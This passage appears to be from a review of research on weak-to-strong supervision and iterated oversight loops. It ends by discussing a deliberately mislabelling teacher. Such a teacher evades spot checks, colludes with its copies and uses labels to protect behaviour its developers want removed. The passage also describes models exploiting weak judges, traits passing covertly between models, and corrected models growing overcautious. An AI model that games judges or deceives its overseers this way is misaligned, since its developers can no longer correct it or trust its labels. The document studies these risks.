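Lang and colleagues tested the theory on real film reviews, with GPT-4 and a smaller model writing the paraphrases. Among negative reviews that contained one of the two words, the rule was wrong on 11% and c was about 0.85. The student was wrong on at most 4% across five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong on 33% and c was about 0.5. The student's error there reached 35% in its worst run, slightly higher than the rule's. A tighter version of the bound had predicted both outcomes. The test covered one task with one very simple teacher, and the researchers could estimate c only by a rough search.

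A similar argument explains coverage expansion. A review that calls a film "wonderful" contains neither word, but one of its paraphrases calls it "incredible". If the student treats the two reviews alike, the paraphrase's label carries over to the original. To guarantee a low error, the theorem assumes that large groups of unlabelled reviews have neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled reviews. A student that followed the mislabelled neighbours would then have to contradict many correct labels. On film reviews the rule could not label, the student's worst error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

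Burns and colleagues had also found by experiment that the result depends on the kind of mistake. They made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different mistakes. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they flipped labels at random, but barely improved on them when they built it so that it could reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's verdict into each question so that the student could copy it, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

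### Skewed teachers and skewed data

A teacher's mistakes often cluster because its training data were lopsided. If nearly every cow in the data stands on grass, the teacher may learn to recognise grass rather than cows. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how such a teacher affects its student by varying the share of atypical examples, such as cows on sand, in the teacher's labelled data and in the unlabelled data that the teacher then labels for the student.

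The theory predicts that, given enough labels, the student beats its teacher if the two shares match. If they differ, the student can do worse than its teacher even with unlimited labels, so balanced unlabelled data is not always best for the student.

In the theory, which covers students and teachers that learn by linear regression, the teacher's predictions are most reliable at the mix of examples it trained on. A student that ignores the background in effect averages the teacher's labels over the unlabelled data, so it inherits the teacher's error at the unlabelled data's mix. Suppose that untypical examples make up 40% of the teacher's training data, 50% of the test and 10% of the unlabelled data. The teacher's mismatch is the 10 points between its training data and the test. If the student represents the background in an entirely different way from the teacher, its mismatch is the 30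 points between the teacher's training data and the unlabelled data. The part of the error that comes from the skew grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is nine times as large for the student.

Experiments on four collections of photographs supported this. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, students outperformed it on all four collections if the unlabelled data were equally skewed, but their average gain shrank as the researchers made the unlabelled data more balanced. Adding atypical examples to the unlabelled data helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data.

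Liu and colleagues also found a partial repair that doesn't require anyone to mark which examples are untypical. After ordinary training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When a teacher trained on skewed data had labelled balanced data, the selection removed many of the untypical examples, so part of the repair was to move the data back towards the mix the teacher was trained on.

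### Learning when to believe the teacher

A developer can also remove suspect labels before the student sees them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a label is right. The network's input is the teacher's internal activity at the end of its answer, which can show signs of an error even when the answer sounds confident. The network learns from a related task with true labels, such as one collection of multiple-choice questions, and then scores the teacher's answers on other collections. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

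On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels that passed were right. The teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, was right on only 52.6% of the test questions. A much larger student, Qwen3-8B, scored 77.3% before training. Training raised its score to 83.8% with randomly chosen labels from this teacher, 84.9% with trusted labels and 85.2% with true ones.

These results also show a weakness of PGR, which credits the student for what it could do before training. By that formula, the student trained on trusted labels recovered 99% of the gap between teacher and ceiling, but it would have recovered 76% before training on any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's own starting score, which gives 96% for the trusted labels and 82% for the random ones.

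Their results for models that taught themselves are more relevant to bootstrapped oversight, because the student has no advantage over its teacher in size or pretraining. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions.

| Model as both teacher and student | Before training | Random labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
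| OLMo2-1B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

Most of each gain came from training on the model's own labels without any filter. Some of that gain may come from practice with the question format, as the general-knowledge models had only been pretrained. The filter added 0.6 to 2.4 points, and that part of the gain relies on true labels from the related task.

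In chess, students trained on the teacher's labels that passed a filter sometimes beat students trained on true labels. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles after learning from the 0.6B model's filtered moves, and 39.9% after learning the official solutions to an equal number of puzzles chosen differently. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, because a random selection of equal difficulty gave the student only 35.9%. A few of the teacher's "mistakes" were also good moves, which a chess engine often rated above the official solution.

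Passing the labels up a chain of larger and larger students, with a new filter at each step, raised the last student's score from 44.1% to 48.2%. The filter works less well when the form of the task changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess, so a developer needs true labels for a fairly similar task.

### Weak critics

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, give the weak model an easier task. It reads the strong model's answer and suggests what to reconsider, such as a missing condition or a case to check, but doesn't label anything or supply the right answer. The strong model then revises its answer. People often help experts this way, by asking about something the expert has overlooked.

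Jin and colleagues first had a smaller model critique a larger one without any training. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, answered and revised, and a version with 3.8 billion wrote the critiques. On IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows precise instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In a similar test on 60 competition problems, critiques from a small Qwen model that could solve 40% of them by itself raised the accuracy of a larger one from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

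The comparison has no condition where the strong model revises without a critique, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt. A further experiment shows how large that part could be. The researchers took 16 answers to each question and gave the strong model the same critique for all of them. The critique was one that had corrected a wrong answer, one picked at random, or one that had made a right answer wrong. If a question had no critique of the required kind, they presumably used another. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was right.

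| What the strong model saw | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A critique that had spoiled an answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| A random critique | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| A critique that had fixed an answer | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On science questions, whether revision helped at all depended on the quality of the critique. On instruction-following tasks, scores rose ten points even after misleading critiques, which suggests that most of the improvement came from rereading the instructions. The researchers needed the right answers to sort the critiques, and a critique that had fixed one answer may simply have given away the solution for the others.

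Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. The strong model answered each question eight times, the weak model criticised each answer, and the strong model revised it. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was right. They then trained the strong model, without showing it the critique, to give each word of its original answer the probability it would have given that word if it had seen the critique. This resembles the method in which a critic sees a reference solution only while labelling, except that a weak model's critique replaces the solution.

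Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The researchers used those same questions to find the best point, so the lasting gain on science may be as small as one percentage point. The filter also depends on knowing which revised answers are right, so it uses outside information, as the filters on judges' verdicts did.

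In these experiments, the smaller model supervises the larger one, as it would have to for supervision to take little compute. But the small critics did not learn to criticise from the models they criticised, so they could have detected flaws that those models tend to miss.

### What carries over to a supervisor

Ji and colleagues call their corrector's work weak-to-strong correction because a small model improved GPT-4's answers. But the strong model produced most of the labels used to train the weak one. The same is usually true when a developer trains a supervisor on a frontier model's labels. This removes much of the advantage that students of weak teachers had, because a supervisor with less pretraining than its teacher will seldom detect a wrong label.

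In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, smaller students also agreed with more of their teachers' mistakes than larger ones did. Those students were still stronger than their teachers, so the trend only suggests a risk for students that are weaker. The image networks show the effect of size more directly. One teacher had 22.4 million parameters and an error of 17.7%. A student less than half its size did slightly better, at 17.3%, while one with 5.1 million parameters did clearly worse, at 19.8%.

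How closely a supervisor is related to its teacher may matter as much as the supervisor's size. Students gained least where they could easily reproduce their teachers' mistakes, and a supervisor from the teacher's model family may reproduce them more easily than an unrelated one. The theory of Liu and colleagues likewise predicts larger gains when teacher and student represent their inputs differently. A developer who has to use a small supervisor could at least start it from another developer's model, though different developers' models share some errors, which limits how much this will help.

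A student doesn't need to be stronger than its teacher to correct the teacher's scattered mistakes. The theorem of Lang and colleagues requires only that the student treat similar inputs alike, and a small model may do that well enough. But a frontier teacher makes few scattered mistakes. If it mislabels 4% of pairs and three quarters of those mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn, correcting all the others would fix one label in 100.

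## What happens when the loop is repeated

Correcting one label in 100 is a small gain, but repeating the process could add to it. A developer could train the teacher on its supervisor's corrections, train a new supervisor on the improved teacher's labels, and so on. Overseeing several generations of models this way depends on the loop working more than once.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

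*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a loop of this kind, now often called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the current model and combining the replies. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved model then helps with harder questions in the next round.

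In one test, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after 40 shuffles, one can ask the model where the item goes after 20, and then where an item in that position goes after another 20. A model that can handle 20 shuffles can therefore help produce correct answers for 40, and training on those answers teaches it to handle 40 by itself.

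In these experiments, a hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. On five artificial tasks, the model learned almost as fast as a model trained on true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, whereas training on true answers took tens of millions of examples. The program's rule for splitting questions was correct, and the program could look up the result of a single shuffle. Every other answer can be computed from that rule and those results, so the loop needed no further information.

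The method assumes that coordinated copies of a model do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the advantage doesn't have to be large, since a team that does 10% better still gives the model something to learn from. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks, such as comparing two designs for a city's transport system.

Errors can also build up. If a model answers each half of a question correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the combined answer is right about 90% of the time. If the model then learns to copy those answers exactly, its accuracy on questions twice as long falls to about 81%. The decline in the experiments was slight, but real tasks may need many more steps.

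In bootstrapped oversight, a trained supervisor takes over some or all of the person's role. Let $q_t$ be the quality of the model's answers after $t$ rounds, $g_t$ the improvement from the supervisor's help and $\ell_t$ the part of it that training fails to pass on. Then

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + g_t - \ell_t$$

The model improves only while $g_t$ is larger than $\ell_t$. Each round therefore has to preserve the supervisor's advantage over the model and most of the benefit of its help. That advantage tends to shrink as the model improves. Each round also has to preserve the original standard of quality, because if the supervisor's standard drifts, the scores it gives can rise while the answers get worse.

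*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person and the model's copies also inspect the model during training. This would give a developer a chance to notice drift if the copies don't share the fault.

### One round with the Aligner corrector

Ji and colleagues tested one round of this process in the draft of *Aligner*, using the corrector for amplification. They compared four answers to each question. A is the original model's answer, and B is the corrected version of A. C is the model's answer after fine-tuning on corrections, and D is the corrected version of C.

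The most important comparison is D with B, because the next round has better answers to learn from only if the model and corrector together do better after the round than before it. The table gives net win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The 7B corrector supervised the two smaller models, and the 13B corrector supervised the largest.

| Comparison | Helpfulness, 7B model | Helpfulness, 13B model | Helpfulness, 70B model | Harmlessness, 70B model |
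|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | +6.2% | +39.8% | +38.3% | +58.6% |
| C over A | +14.0% | +28.4% | +8.2% | +61.6% |
| C over B | −15.1% | −10.4% | −53.1% | +8.9% |
| D over C | +2.4% | +2.2% | +8.9% | +3.4% |
| D over B | −11.5% | −11.9% | −50.1% | +11.9% |

Harmlessness improved at every step for every model size. But D was less helpful than B at all three sizes, which Ji and colleagues call a consistent failure of the iterated method. They attribute it mainly to the fine-tuned models' conservative answers, and see a conflict between the original model's objective of being useful and the corrector's objective of making answers safe.

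The corrector also had little left to add. For the 70B model, GPT-4 rated C and D equally helpful in 86% of comparisons, even though its instructions discouraged ties, presumably because the corrector left most of the cautious answers almost unchanged. It had learned to remove harm and expand refusals, so it may have found nothing to fix in answers that were safe but unhelpful.

The draft describes the 70B model's training data inconsistently, in one place as corrected versions of the stronger model's own answers and in another as corrected versions of answers from the much smaller Alpaca-7B. If the second description is right, the 70B model's large loss of helpfulness came partly from imitating edited answers from a weaker model.

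The results for the 7B model show that adding net win rates together can mislead. C beat A by a wider margin than B did, but lost to B when GPT-4 compared them directly. Ji and colleagues drew a diagram of a second round but reported no results for it, and they never retrained the corrector. Their experiment shows that a fixed supervisor can run out of useful corrections after one round, but not whether a supervisor that also improved would do better.

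### Models that score their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and judge answers, so the judge changed as the model was trained. In each round, their version of Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new question and scored every answer three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The trained model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

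Before the first round, the model learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. An earlier version of the model had written the scores and reasons in those examples, but the researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

| Stage | Judge agrees with people on pairs | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length |
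|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human answers | 65.1% | – | – |
| Scoring examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| One round on its own scores | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| Two rounds on its own scores | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

Both skills improved in each round, but most of the improvement in judging came from human data. The scoring examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. Those rounds included no new examples of judging, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

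The improvement in answering is harder to assess, because the answers more than doubled in length and GPT-4 judged which answers won. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and agreed that later versions were better. On tests with known answers, accuracy fell over the two rounds, from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics problems and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions. The other measures were still improving when the experiment ended, although the researchers expected the gains to level off in practice.

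*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added direct training in judging. The model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared pairs of its own verdicts and trained on the ones it preferred. When answers had scores close to the best or worst, the researchers used length to choose between them, which kept answers from getting longer. As in the earlier work, the model first learned to judge from human rankings.

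Over four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. A version without the extra training in judging reached 35.5% and had almost stopped improving by the fourth round. The judge improved much less clearly. On 170 pairs of answers, it agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time after the fourth round, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the increase did not last in later rounds.

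The model's comparison of verdicts also became biased. Before training, it preferred the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round, it did so 98% of the time, regardless of the answer's quality. When two verdicts gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%. Training on these choices taught the judge to give high scores. Its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that its bias toward the first verdict hindered further progress in the third.

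### A judge retrained on constructed pairs

A loop can avoid this problem if the judge's training labels do not depend on its own verdicts. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, extended the idea of constructed pairs to a loop of three models. A challenger writes tasks that are hard for a solver, the solver learns to answer them, and a judge provides the rewards for both. After each round, the judge trains on two kinds of pair:

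- The solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from the solver's replies to several smaller questions counts as better than the solver's direct answer. This is the assumption behind iterated amplification.

Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the loop, to check the labels. In the first round, it agreed with 88% of the labels on the first kind of pair, ignoring ties, but with only 21% on the second kind, because the solver was still too weak for splitting a task to help. Agreement on the second kind was above 50% from the fourth round onwards and later reached 70–80%. Agreement on the first kind fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder for both models, so the two kinds of pair were useful at different stages.

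The solver, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, improved through all ten rounds. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests scored by model judges. When the judge was not retrained, the solver improved about as much for three rounds, then levelled off at 52.7 and 16.4. Retraining the judge accounted for about a sixth of the gain on checkable tests and two-fifths of the gain on open-ended ones. Two competing methods, one of which based its rewards on majority votes, peaked after two rounds.

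Chu and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a judge can keep improving a model over many rounds without new human labels. The "zero" in the name refers only to data added during the loop. The judge began as an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers had used both people and AI to select its preference data. The solvers tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether an 8-billion-parameter judge could keep up with a much stronger solver.

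### Traits that pass through unrelated labels

Labels can pass on more than judgements of quality. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tune a student on those numbers and ask it about animals, it often shows the same preference.

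Subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). In ordinary teaching, any capable student could learn the lesson. The teacher's numbers are meaningless to a human reader but carry slight statistical traces of its internal state, and a student with nearly the same parameters responds to the numbers in a similar way.

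*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the direction without the instruction was enough for the student to acquire it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this transfer of traits to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If so, the risk depends on how a developer trains the student as well as on the models involved.

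A judge can pass on a trait without writing any of the student's training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write number sequences. The judge was a copy of the same model, told to love a certain animal. The researchers calculated how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to each sequence, and used the results to choose a preferred and a rejected sequence. They trained one student on these choices and another on the same choices reversed.

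After the first round of DPO, the two students' preferences differed by 13.3 on the researchers' scale for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. All three differences shrank in the second round. The abstract reports that such traits can strengthen over repeated rounds, as happened when students imitated the preferred sequences instead. That method had much smaller effects, but the difference for lions grew from 2.3 to 3.7. A more ordinary judge, which read two sequences and named the one it preferred, had a weaker influence. When its bias came only from its instructions, its choices did not produce the expected difference.

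*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether rewards could pass a trait from one model to another. The student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored each string by the probability it assigned to that string. The students saw no text from the judge. In 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, animals and method, the student's preference shifted measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. For example, a shift within the observed range would change the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers sampled the student's answers in twelve combinations, and its choice of animal changed in only two of them.

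Kim and Choi did not detect the effect when the judges were larger or came from another model family. Those judges' scores still contained the preference, but it raised the scores of different strings, and these did not move the student in the same direction. Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude or harsh answers. Some students shifted towards the same preferences, by up to one percentage point in the choices implied by their scores.

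Given these results, hidden transfer is more likely in loops where the teacher and supervisor share a base model. The *Aligner* correctors started from Llama 2 and Gemma, so they were unlikely to have picked up GPT-4's traits this way. They could still have learned GPT-4's visible habits, such as its style of refusing, from the content of its edits.

### Whether the loop amplifies a model's faults

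The main objection to model-made feedback is that it could amplify alignment failures. A model with a fault is likely to miss that fault when labelling, so its supervisor learns to accept it. The supervisor then passes the fault to the next model it trains, which writes the next round of labels. Without human oversight, the fault may go unnoticed, and a model that understood its training could use the labels to protect behaviour its developers would want to remove. The objection applies to methods such as Constitutional AI, where a model's judgments help train its successor.

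The size of the danger depends on how the labels are used. If 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and a student imitates those answers exactly, 20% of the student's answers will also be flattering. But suppose a judge sees two answers at a time and always picks the flattering one when there is only one. Then the share of chosen answers that flatter is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^2 = 36\%$$

If each new model imitates the chosen answers, the share of flattering answers rises to 59% in the next round and 83% in the round after. The share grows more slowly if the judge's bias is weaker. For example, if the judge picks the flattering answer in 60% of the pairs that contain exactly one, it rises from 20% to 23%, 27% and 31% over three rounds.

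The best answer comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and a tendency to give harmful advice, and trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. When each model imitated the previous one's answers, the trait usually persisted or faded. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 rounds without growing. Growth was rare and easily disrupted. In one case, adding two examples to the 24 that had taught the original trait made it decline instead of grow. In a similar test with free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Models whose traits did grow often became incoherent, and some eventually wrote little except emojis.

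With DPO, by contrast, traits grew reliably and sometimes reached an extreme when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its recent answers to those of the original model. The setup made growth likely, since every comparison rewarded whatever distinguished the newer model. They used it to represent users who come to prefer a model's latest habits. When they restarted from the original model in each round, the growth mostly disappeared. The imitation experiments also restarted each time, which may explain part of their stability.

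Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop was closer to the risky case because it used DPO and started each round from the previous round's model. The model's answers more than doubled in length over two rounds, as repeated selection by a judge that favors long answers would produce. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge increasingly favored high scores, which is another example of a bias strengthening inside a loop.

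On this evidence, continued training on preferences risks amplifying a model's faults, but training on model-made data does not automatically do so. Restarting from an earlier model is an easy precaution, but it does not remove a fault that persists without growing. A supervisor that accepts the same dangerous mistake in round 20 as in round one has failed at oversight, even if the mistake has not become more common.

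### Three ways a teacher can mislabel

If a teacher's errors are random, most of the mechanisms from the earlier experiments still work. A majority vote over several attempts at a label will often correct a mistake, a student can smooth out scattered mistakes by treating similar questions alike, and a filter can select the better attempts. Repeating the loop does little extra harm, because the errors tend to differ from round to round and do not push the model in a consistent direction.

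A consistent blind spot is harder to correct. Suppose a teacher never notices when a legal answer relies on a repealed law. It will approve such answers on every attempt, so voting cannot help, and a supervisor trained on its labels will probably learn to approve them too. Splitting the task might help if the teacher knows about the repeal but overlooks it in a long answer. Otherwise, the correction has to come from the student's pretraining, from labellers with different blind spots or from a reference answer. Constructed pairs can also work, but only if someone thinks to make pairs in which one answer relies on a repealed law and the other doesn't. In a loop like J-Zero, the solver's assembled and direct answers might both cite the repealed law, and the judge would learn nothing about the error from comparing them.

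Reinforcement learning makes a blind spot more dangerous because the model in training can discover and exploit it. Liu and colleagues trained small judges on a stronger model's labels, then trained other models against those judges. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the models learned to earn high scores with adversarial answers that exploited the judges' weaknesses. The same tactics worked on Arena-Hard, a public test with a different judge, and even against a judge as capable as GPT-4.1. A second judge may therefore miss the problem if it has a similar weakness.

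A teacher that mislabels on purpose defeats more of these mechanisms, because it can give wrong labels even where it is able to label correctly. Labelling being easier than answering doesn't help if the teacher can identify the right label and withholds it. Copies of the teacher might share its aim, so their votes would not be independent. The teacher could also label accurately wherever it predicted a check and concentrate its wrong labels on one kind of question, where a student would learn them as a pattern. The experiments with biased judges come closest to this case, but researchers gave those judges their preferences, and the judges weren't trying to avoid detection.

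Information that the teacher can neither control nor anticipate still helps. If a teacher mislabels 1% of items and a developer checks 300 at random against trustworthy answers, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The calculation holds wherever the teacher makes its mistakes, provided it cannot predict which items the developer will check. Labels from unrelated models can add evidence, and a supervisor with a different base model is less likely to acquire the teacher's hidden traits. But random checks require a person or system that can recognise the right label, and the labels that matter most for oversight are often hard for people to check. The developer also has to repeat the checks in every round, because an honest teacher's successor may not label honestly.
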